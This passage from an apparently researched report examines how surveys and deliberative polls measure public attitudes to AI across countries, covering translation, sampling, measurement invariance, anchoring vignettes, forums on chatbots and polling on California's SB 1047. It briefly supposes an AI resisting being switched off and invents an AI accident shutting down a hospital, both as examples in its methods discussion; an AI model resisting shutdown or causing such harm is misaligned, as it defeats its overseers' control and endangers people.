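| World Risk Poll, 2019 | 142 | Telephone or face to face | Whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm |

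Gallup tested its questions about AI in 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK, which Lau and Nugroho describe in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. One draft question asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many refused to choose. A woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked about each emotion separately.

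When a survey asks about worry and positive feelings separately, a country can score high on both. In the Netherlands, 67% were worried, but positive feelings were more common than negative ones. If Gallup compared the shares of people with at least one feeling of each kind, more than 67% must have felt something positive, and at least a third must have felt both. The result also depends on which emotions Gallup listed and how it sorted them. The most common answer was curiosity, which apparently counts as positive, but people can be curious about something they consider dangerous.

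Gallup put these questions only to people who had heard of AI. This sensibly avoids collecting answers from people who have no real opinion, but it means the percentages describe very different shares of each population. In Singapore 96% of adults had heard of AI, and in Malawi 12%. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people per country, so only about 120 Malawians would have answered, with a margin of error of about nine points. Even if all of them had said they were worried, they would have represented only 12% of Malawian adults.

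Ipsos surveys most countries through online panels, and has long warned in the notes to its global polls that its samples in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. This can hide differences between countries. Suppose an online panel can reach half of a country's adults, and 60% of them are excited about AI, compared with 30% of everyone else (invented figures). An online poll would show 60%, but the true figure would be 45%. If the panel could reach 95% of adults in a second country with the same two percentages, the poll would again show 60%, but the true figure would be 58.5%. The polls would show no difference between the countries, although the true figures were 13.5 points apart.

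Education and income probably affect people's feelings about AI. Pew found that people with less education, and those who use the internet less, were more likely to be mainly concerned. The online samples in poorer countries may therefore make those countries look keener on AI than they are. This could explain some of the gap between Latin America's results in the Ipsos survey and in the World Risk Poll.

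### More use, more worry, and the reverse

The seven worried Western countries averaged 29% daily use of AI, against 17% in the other 30. (Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that a median of 43% used AI daily, but Antipov gives 43% as the share who had ever used it, which fits the other figures much better.) It would be easy to conclude that using AI makes people worry. Within countries, however, daily users were the least worried:

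| | Use AI daily | Use it less often | Have never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Something other than AI use can raise worry for everyone in a country. American daily users were about as worried as Canadians who had never used AI, so whatever separates the two countries matters at least as much as how often people use AI. Translation can explain little of the gap, since most people in both countries answer in English.

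Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup who wrote *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. Other surveys don't support the claim that this worry is unique to the West. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports data from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration between research institutes. The survey asked how worried people were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. The share who were worried was highest in the Philippines (82%) and near the lowest in Finland (43%). It was 68% in the US, and the average was 60%.

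Attitudes also differ among Western countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the US with Canada, Australia and Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI, and YouGov has found that English-speaking countries are more negative about it than western European ones.

### How equally worried countries could give different answers

Translation can change the strength of a question. In English, "concerned" is usually milder than "worried", but a Spanish translator would normally use *preocupado* for both. "Risk" may become a word closer to "danger". Asking about even a slightly different feeling can change how countries rank. In a survey of 17 markets, YouGov found that Indonesia (34%) and Poland (33%) had the largest shares of people who felt "cautious" about AI's growing role in daily life, while France (27%), the US (26%) and Britain (25%) had the largest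 shares who felt "concerned".

The term "AI" means different things to different people. In Gallup's trial interviews, most people took it to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup described common uses and named AI tools that are familiar in each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but it also means asking people in different countries about different products. People also differ in how much experience they have with these tools. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North use generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South.

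A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others prefer the ends of a scale or the middle. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) compared students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the US and found that the East Asian students chose the midpoint more often, while the Americans chose the extremes more often. The differences were small and did not change how the countries compared on average. Still, a difference of a few points matters in a ranking where countries are only one or two points apart.

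Ipsos asks people both whether AI makes them excited and whether it makes them nervous, which offers a partial check on the habit of agreeing. Somebody who agrees with everything will say yes to both. Ipsos says that often the same people feel both, and some of them may simply agree with any statement. Likewise, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that between 2024 and 2025 the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59%, while the share who said these products made them nervous also rose. But a habit of agreeing can't explain the regional pattern by itself. If Asians merely agreed more than Europeans, they would report more excitement and more nervousness, whereas Ipsos finds Europeans more nervous.

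Answers can also differ between countries because of real differences in something other than AI, such as trust in regulation. Pew found that people who are enthusiastic about AI tend to trust their own country to regulate it. Only 22% of Greeks have that trust (Pew Research Center, 2025), and Greece is one of the more concerned countries. A Greek and a Finn could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether anyone competent is in charge. But trust doesn't fully explain concern. In the US, 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, yet the two parties were equally concerned.

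Diego-Rosell suggested that the results in places such as Egypt and Palestine may partly reflect the stress people already live under, and said that Gallup could not tell from its data how much of the feeling was specific to AI. Gallup could partly answer this using its World Poll, in which it has long asked people whether they felt worried for much of the previous day. If people in countries with more everyday worry also report more worry about AI, then part of their reported worry about AI has little to do with the technology itself.

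### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a scale works the same way in each country or group. Without it, researchers can't compare average scores. The idea starts from a simple model of how a person answers one question:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how worried the person really is about AI. The loading is how much the answer rises for each extra unit of worry. The intercept is the answer the model predicts for someone with no worry. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question.

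Suppose people in two countries are equally worried, with an average of 2 units, and the loading is 0.8 in both. In country A the intercept is 1.4. In country B it is 1.8, perhaps because the translator chose a milder word that more people are willing to accept. The errors cancel out in a large sample, so on a five-point scale the average answers are:

- Country A: 1.4 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.0
- Country B: 1.8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4

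The gap of 0.4 points comes entirely from the intercept. It would look bigger in a news story, because pollsters usually report the share of people who choose one of the top two answers. If answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1, that share would be about 32% in A and 46% in B, a difference of 14 percentage points between two equally worried countries.

Researchers test for invariance in three steps, each stricter than the last:

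| Level | What must be the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: which questions go together | Whether the trait has the same parts |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How strongly worry relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The structure, loadings and intercepts | Average worry |

The scale fails the first step if people in one country treat fear of job losses and fear of losing control as a single worry, while people in another treat them as unrelated. It fails the second if the same change in worry produces a different change in answers in each country. A one-unit rise in worry adds 0.8 points to the average answer with a loading of 0.8, but only 0.4 points with a loading of 0.4, so the second country would look calmer even if worry had risen equally in both. In countries A and B above, the scale would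 pass the first two steps and fail the third.

Researchers fit the model to all the countries at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, then requiring the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts too. If the model fits noticeably worse after either requirement is added, that kind of equality doesn't hold. A common rule is that the CFI, an index of fit that runs from 0 to 1, should not fall by more than 0.01. When only one or two questions fail, researchers can often let the loadings or intercepts for those questions differ and compare averages using the rest.

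The test needs several questions about the same trait. Most headline figures, including Pew's, come from a single question, so nobody can check whether that question's intercept is the same in Italy and India.

A scale can also pass the test when the countries' scores aren't comparable. Suppose people in country B are no more worried about AI, but a habit of agreeing raises their answers by 0.4 points on every question about AI worry. If all the questions have the same loading, their answers would look exactly like those of people who were more worried, and the scale would pass. Including opposite statements, such as "AI makes me nervous" and "AI makes me calm", would expose the habit, because agreeing with both would raise the worry score on the first and lower it on the second.

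### How AI scales have done

Few scales for attitudes to AI have gone through all three steps in many countries. Sindermann and colleagues (2021) gave a five-item scale to 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the UK. The scale includes the statements "I fear artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". The items divided similarly into acceptance and fear in all three samples. A similar structure is only the first step, and doesn't by itself justify saying one country is more afraid than another.

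On knowledge tests, a question's difficulty corresponds to the intercept, so Hornberger and colleagues dropped the two questions that were easier in some countries than in others.

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested the European Social Survey's questions about human values in 20 countries. The structure and loadings were similar enough to compare how values relate to other attitudes, but the intercepts differed too much to justify comparing countries' average scores. There is little reason to expect average scores for "worry about AI" to be more comparable, since it is a newer idea than most human values and people's picture of AI varies more from place to place. Gallup plans to check whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers as its survey expands.

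### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a way to correct for differences in how respondents use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and then rate a few short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same imaginary people, any differences in those ratings should reflect how respondents use the scale.

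King and colleagues tried this in China and Mexico with a question about how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. In the raw answers, the Chinese reported more influence than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades and China had no competitive national elections. One vignette described a man without clean drinking water who can't vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. When the researchers placed people relative to the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese on influence.

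For AI, a survey might use two invented people. Ana has heard that her employer may bring in AI, thinks about it once a month and has changed nothing in her life. Ben thinks about AI every night, sleeps badly and has stopped saving for retirement because he doubts there will be one. Respondents rate their own worry, then Ana's and Ben's, from 1 to 5:

| | Own worry | Ana's worry | Ben's worry | Position |
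|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in country A | 3 | 2 | 4 | Between Ana and Ben |
| Respondent in country B | 4 | 3 | 5 | Between Ana and Ben |

The raw answers differ by a full point, but both people place themselves between Ana and Ben. The respondent in B just uses higher numbers. The vignettes also give the scale some meaning, since "more worried than Ana but less than Ben" describes a person better than "somewhat concerned" does.

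The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the imaginary people. It would fail if respondents found worry embarrassing and played down their own but not Ben's. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the vignettes as describing the same level of worry. That may fail too, because in a country with few pensions, Ben's decision about retirement wouldn't be much evidence of how worried he is. Some people will also rate Ana as more worried than Ben, and their own answers can't be placed as precisely against the vignettes.

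Vignettes take up interview time, though King and colleagues pointed out that a survey can give them to a random subset of respondents and use the results to adjust everyone's answers. Vignettes would correct for differences in how people use the response scale and for some of the effects of translation, but not for a sample that leaves out villages, or for people in two countries meaning different things by "AI".

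### Minorities within a country

A national average can be right while the figure for a minority is badly wrong. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites British health surveys that were meant to be nationally representative. One put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, while estimates for the European majority did not differ this much.

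Survey errors about small groups are easy to miss because they barely change the national average. A group that makes up 2% of the population accounts for about 20 people in a sample of 1,000, so the margin of error for that group alone is about 22 points. If the group's figure were wrong by 30 points, the national average would move by only 0.6 points. Weighting can't make up for members of the group who refused because they distrusted the interviewer, or who didn't speak the language of the survey.

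Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently. In 38 papers, researchers designed the survey without feedback from participants, and 11 papers had no author from the countries they studied. Such surveys may omit a group's main worry. A survey that asks about job losses and extinction but not about police use of face recognition could make a heavily policed minority appear unworried. Gallup's trial interviews are better practice, but 48 people in four countries can't represent every minority in those countries, let alone the populations of more than 140.

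Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses from AI. The rest is variation between people in the same country, including randomness in how they answer, so knowing that someone is American or Finnish is a poor guide to whether that person is worried. Even a 5% share allows visible gaps between countries. By a rough calculation, if 60% of people were worried in the average country, the figure for about two-thirds of countries would fall between 50% and 69%.

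### Comparisons that are defensible now

Large gaps between countries are fairly reliable when they recur in surveys with different designs. The US is high on worry in Gallup's yes/no questions, on concern in Pew's three-way choice and on nervousness in Ipsos's agreement scale, and it is above average for worry about jobs in the International Social Survey Programme. It's unlikely that wording, translation and sampling all exaggerate American worry. Two sources also suggest that South Korea is relatively relaxed. It had the lowest concern in Pew's survey, and in the other source it was consistently comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

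Exact rankings are unreliable, and Bautista and colleagues warn against them for the many countries near the middle. With about 1,450 respondents per country, a gap of three or four points could easily be chance, even before accounting for translation. The survey's interviews also ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so people in some countries may have answered before most had heard of ChatGPT, and people in others well after.

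Trends within a country are safer to interpret than gaps between countries, because a question's intercept, like any other constant fault, cancels out if it stays the same over time. Comparing the size of two countries' trends is harder because it also requires equal loadings in both countries.

Researchers can also compare the choices people make. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation won more often in all seven countries, although in China the difference could have been due to chance. Because people had to pick one proposal from each pair, those who tend to rate everything high had no extra influence on the result. The same survey found that agreement with "AI requires regulation" was highest in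 China, the UK and the US, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from a seven-point scale, which that habit can distort. The strength of the preference for safety is also hard to compare between countries, because careless answers pull the results towards 50–50. India's weaker preference might partly reflect more careless answers. The samples came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and education, so they probably missed many poor and rural people in India and South Africa.

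Lists of causes and concerns have the same advantage. When YouGov asked people in Western countries for the most likely causes of human extinction, between 9% and 16% in each country included robots or AI in their top three, far fewer than chose nuclear war. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

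None of this shows whether people in worried countries understand AI better or worse than people elsewhere. Gallup asked whether people had heard of AI and Pew asked how much they had heard, so both measured exposure rather than knowledge. The closest comparison of knowledge is the three-country student test, in which German students did better than British and American students. In YouGov's polling, the English-speaking countries are more negative about AI. Students don't represent the public, and three countries are too few to establish a pattern, but there is little other evidence for ranking countries by how much their people know about AI.

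## Deliberation and information, and whether informed opinion differs

The experiments on wording gave people at most a few pages to read about AI, whereas a deliberative poll gives people a day or a weekend to study an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method to find out what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider the issue properly. A deliberative poll on AI could show whether people who study the subject become more or less worried.

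### How a deliberative poll works

The method has six parts:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the population and survey its opinions, usually adding some knowledge questions.
2. They give participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, after outside advisers have checked it for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, and each group chooses questions for experts.
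4. Experts who disagree with one another answer those questions in front of everybody.
5. Participants take the first survey again.
6. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion.

The groups don't have to agree. *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics* explains that the result is a count of individual opinions, as in an ordinary poll. Fishkin calls it the "considered judgement of the public". *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that average opinions often change substantially between the two surveys and that participants' knowledge tends to improve.

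Researchers need the control group because other things can also change opinions between the two surveys. Suppose a deliberation about AI takes place in the same month as a widely reported accident in which an AI system shuts down a hospital (all figures invented):

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants worried about AI | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| Controls worried about AI | 50% | 64% | +14 |
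| Participants' average test score out of 10 | 4.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Controls' average test score out of 10 | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |

Worry rose by 8 points among people who deliberated and by 14 among the controls, who didn't, so deliberation lowered worry by 6 points. Without the controls, it would seem to have raised it. Participants' scores rose by 2.5 points on the second test, but the controls' scores also rose, by 0.8, perhaps because they had read about the accident or looked up an answer. Deliberation therefore added 1.7 points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed equally if nobody had deliberated. That assumption is most plausible when people are assigned to the groups at random.

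### Four countries discuss chatbots

Some of the most detailed results on AI come from a forum that Meta, which makes AI chatbots, ran in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, and 1,108 controls. The participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human, remember past conversations or act as romantic partners. Both surveys included five knowledge questions, and the briefing contained all the answers.

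| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct answers, before | 30% | 36% | 35% | 41% |
| Average share of correct answers, after | 34% | 48% | 45% | 50% |
| Thought AI has a positive impact, before | 78% | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| Thought AI has a positive impact, after | 82% | 61% | 75% | 54% |

Participants learned most about what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", where the share of correct answers rose by 7 to 21 percentage points. But even after the weekend, the average participant got at most half of the questions right. Among the Americans, 37% chose the accurate description of how chatbots work, up from 30%, and 24% knew what kind of data developers use to train them.

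Some of the gain may not be learning. Chang and colleagues give no test scores for the control group, so they can't show how much people improve just by seeing the questions twice. They also found that scores rose most where fewer people chose "don't know", which they took as a sign that people had acquired new knowledge rather than corrected false beliefs. But people may also have become more willing to guess. If 20% of participants switched from "don't know" to a blind guess among four options, the share of correct answers would rise by 5 points.

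After the weekend, more participants in every country thought that AI has a positive impact. The Brazilians learned much less than the Germans, but their opinion of AI improved almost as much (4.1 points against 4.6). Four countries are too few to test for a relationship between learning and opinion, but there is no sign in these figures that the facts changed people's minds. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose by 7 to 12 points, and some of them may have become more positive because they liked it.

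In Spain and the US, participants' agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, but in all four countries fewer participants thought that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically. This fits the hypothesis that knowledge changes which dangers people worry about.

Chang and colleagues did compare participants with controls on the proposals themselves. About 30 of roughly 150 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce seven or eight, so the forum changed some opinions. The largest change in Brazil was in support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user, which fell by 1.1 points relative to the controls on a scale from 0 to 10. None of the topics was extinction or loss of control.

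### Norwegians discuss AI in government

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, studied a smaller deliberation but found a larger change. In June and September 2022, 118 Norwegians discussed whether their government should use AI in three kinds of decision: where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners get parole. Another 89 people were controls. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives their average support on a scale from 1 to 7:

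| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Effect of deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.2 → 4.3 | +0.9 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.1 | +0.8 |
| Parole | 3.6 → 4.5 | 3.5 → 3.4 | +1.0 |

The controls hardly changed, so the event almost certainly caused the rise. The average participant went from slightly opposing the use of AI in parole decisions to slightly supporting it.

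Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental evidence that knowledge increases support. But they asked people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it, and an event that makes people feel well informed can raise those ratings even if their knowledge doesn't increase.

The size of the change is also hard to explain by knowledge of AI alone. Participants' self-rated knowledge of AI rose by about half a standard deviation more than the controls' did. The weak correlations in studies that used knowledge tests suggest that a gain that size should reduce worry by about 0.05 standard deviations, whereas support for AI in these three decisions rose by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because supporting a particular use of AI isn't the opposite of worrying about AI, but they differ by a factor of at least ten.

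Participants may have learned something that tests of AI literacy don't cover. They also reported knowing more about how officials currently settle refugees and choose people for sick-leave meetings, and an algorithm may look better to someone who has just learned how the existing system works. Or they may have come to trust the experts they met. Adding a group that only read the briefing would show how much the reading contributed.

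### Later forums

Meta and Stanford held another forum, on AI agents, in October 2024. It had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards but still struggled with technical points such as hallucinations. In several countries, many more people saw benefits in AI after deliberating. But fewer agreed that AI would make people less lonely, a statement that had gained agreement in all four countries in the 2023 forum.

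In November 2025, five more companies, including Microsoft, joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in the US and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve the final action. These answers are more useful to a developer than "somewhat concerned" because they show what people object to and what would reassure them.

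A month earlier, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado had deliberated on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Like the company forums, this event concerned the uses of AI and the rules for them. None of these events can show what a representative group would think about extinction from AI after a weekend of study. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), calls for a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop, which would almost certainly have to discuss extinction.

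### The audience at Harvard

The Harvard study asked about extinction directly, but it was not a deliberative poll. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, wrote it with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares also gave the talk, which lasted about 13 minutes and summarised the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

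The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the effect look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so 20 points was the smallest possible rise in the median. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks the changes down by how much people said they had already heard about the arguments:

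| Already heard | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Learning would produce this pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn, but so would persuasion, because they had heard the fewest replies to Soares's arguments. The "expert" row describes only ten people, two of whom changed their answer.

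The starting estimates are more informative. Before the event, people who already knew the arguments gave roughly the same estimates as people who didn't. Afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. If learning these arguments raised people's estimates permanently, those who had learned them earlier should have started out higher. Perhaps Soares made the case better than whatever the others had read, or perhaps the newcomers' estimates will drift back down as they hear counterarguments. The groups may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

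The newcomers' confidence also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether or not its claims are correct.

An ordinary control group would have added little, because outside events were unlikely to change people's estimates within an hour. A more useful comparison would have been a second audience that heard a sceptic speak for 13 minutes and answer equally tough questions. If that audience's mean estimate had fallen by 6 points, it would suggest that audiences move towards the view of whoever is speaking. The study also needed a knowledge test that asked people, before and after, to explain why an AI might resist being switched off and why some researchers doubt that it would. Anyone who could explain both afterwards but not before would have learned something, whether or not their estimate changed.

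The results may not apply to people who would never attend such an event. About 180 people came and 89 of them completed both surveys. Before Soares spoke, 93% of those 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

### Who writes the briefing

Everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing, so any slant in it could affect the whole result. To guard against this, Fishkin has outsiders check it. For the 2025 forum on AI agents, the reviewers included academics and non-profits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Participants also work in small groups to choose questions for the experts, so they can ask about anything the briefing left out.

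These are reasonable protections against an unfair account of a proposal, but they do less to address which proposals participants are given. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants choose among a limited set of options. At the 2023 forum, participants could say how human a chatbot should seem, but no proposal addressed whether Meta should be building more powerful AI.

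Extinction would be an especially hard subject to brief people on, because experts disagree so widely about its likelihood that even giving the highest and lowest estimates equal space would be a decision about how seriously to take each. The order of the speakers might also matter. *Expert hearings in mini-publics* describes an experiment in which 35 people heard health experts one day and legal and social experts the next, while another 35 heard them in the opposite order. A deliberation on AI could vary the order of optimists and pessimists in the same way, to check whether opinions depend on who spoke last.

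### Who turns up

Few people will give up a weekend to discuss AI. The Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 names at random from the population, and 207 people (less than 1%) took part. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%. Reweighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but it didn't adjust for education or interest in AI.

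Fishkin's answer is to check whether participants match the population in attitudes as well as age and education. At Meta's 2023 forum, participants and controls began with similar opinions in three of the countries. In Germany they differed slightly on 13 of 36 proposals.

That comparison leaves out people who weren't interested in taking part. YouGov surveyed 16,344 people for the forum, and both the participants and the controls came from the third who said they would like to join, so the two groups could match each other and still differ from the other two-thirds. The two groups also dropped out at different rates, with 39% of the people invited to the forum taking part and 74% of the controls finishing. The participants who stayed may have been more enthusiastic about AI to begin with, or more willing to change their minds.

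A 2021 deliberative poll on climate change had a better design. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and colleagues, the polling organisation NORC drew two separate samples from its randomly recruited panel. One sample of 962 people deliberated, and the other, of 661, only answered the surveys.

### Pressure from the group

People in a discussion may go along with whoever is most confident. Fishkin replies that nobody has to reach a consensus and that participants give their final answers anonymously. Stanford's online platform also limits each contribution to 45 seconds and prompts people who haven't spoken. Anonymity removes the embarrassment of disagreeing, but people who have heard one argument ten times and another once may still give more weight to the one they heard more often.

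When researchers assign people to groups at random, as they did in Norway, they can test whether discussion influenced opinions by checking whether members of the same group end up more alike than chance would explain. Greater similarity wouldn't prove that members gave in to pressure, because one group may have heard a good argument that another missed.

In the climate poll, participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear power plants, so the changes don't look like everybody giving in to one side because of pressure or a slanted briefing. Republicans and Democrats mostly moved in the same direction, whereas in Dan Kahan's surveys the highest scorers were the most divided. Giving both sides the same briefing may explain the difference.

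### Cost, and a public that does not exist

DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide, but describes them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale. Inviting fewer people can save money. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents 20 proposals from 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. A group that size can write thoughtful proposals, but its margin of error, about 15 percentage points, is too wide to show what share of the population would support them.

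Fishkin and colleagues hope to cut costs with their automated moderator, which ran 104 groups in the climate poll. Replacing the participants with AI has not worked so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents from the survey records of people who had deliberated about nuclear reactors in South Korea in 2017. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

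The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic objection. If deliberation changes participants' opinions a lot, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result, so she asks in what sense it represents them. Fishkin and colleagues reply that it represents what the whole public, including those people, would think under good conditions. They add that news coverage can pass on the participants' reasons, and that cheaper technology could eventually let everybody deliberate.

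Only the first defends the existing results, since the last two are hopes about the future. That defence is fair as long as nobody reports the second survey as current public opinion. A headline saying that 54% of Americans think AI has a positive impact would have been wrong in 2023, even if the forum was perfectly run, because hardly any Americans had spent a weekend on the subject.

### Deliberation compared with a knowledge test

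| | Knowledge test | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Measures what people know now, but not what they would think if they knew more | Measures what people think after studying, but not what they know unless it includes a good test |
| Scale | Thousands of people | Usually a few hundred |
| Cost | A few minutes of each person's time | A day or more of each person's time, plus experts and a briefing |
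| Repeatability | Easy until the questions go out of date | Hard, because each event has a new briefing, new experts and new discussions |

If a second deliberative poll on AI gave a different result from the first, it would be hard to tell whether public opinion had changed or only the event had. The survey taken before participants deliberate doesn't have that problem, so researchers could use it to track opinion over time.

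Deliberation is most useful for questions that have no correct answer. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society is willing to accept. People who have heard the arguments can judge this better.

A cheaper compromise is to put the briefing inside an ordinary survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told a national sample of Americans about AI's benefits and then about concerns over its negative effects. This approach reaches far more people than a forum can, but respondents can't question an expert or hear how other people see the problem.

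The two methods also work well together. A Danish deliberative poll on breast cancer screening tested participants on 13 items about concepts and numbers, and examined whether their opinions were stable and consistent (*Mammography screening*). A poll on AI risk could do the same with questions on misuse, loss of control and safety testing, and ask about worry separately. It would need about 400 participants and 400 controls to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in worry of a fifth of a standard deviation. If people's answers are fairly stable (a correlation of 0.8 between the two surveys), about 140 of each would be enough, or somewhat more to allow for people in the same group influencing each other. Meta's 2023 forum had more than 300 participants and more than 200 controls in every country.

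## How lawmakers and campaigners use the numbers

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, so a lawmaker who wants to know what voters think of an AI bill usually has to rely on ordinary polls. Many of these come from groups that want the bill to pass or fail.

Pollsters ran at least seven polls on California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to guard against disasters such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does more than $500 million of damage. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on the computing power to train a model, or more than $10 million on modifying one. They would have had to write a safety plan, follow it and undergo a yearly outside audit.

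### One bill, several descriptions

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the first of these polls. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support. The question described the bill as requiring companies to test their most powerful systems, add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could do something like shut down the power grid, and answer to the state's attorney general if they failed. It included no costs or arguments against the bill.

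The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) included arguments from both sides in its polling on SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the results of AIPI's July poll as 59% in favour of the bill and 20% against. AIPI found 65% in favour in early August.

A few days later, another survey found that only 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the question but doesn't name a client. The American Prospect reported that the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, was promoting the poll. Respondents read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and that small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people expected companies to leave California and take jobs with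 them. The question didn't mention safety tests or catastrophes.

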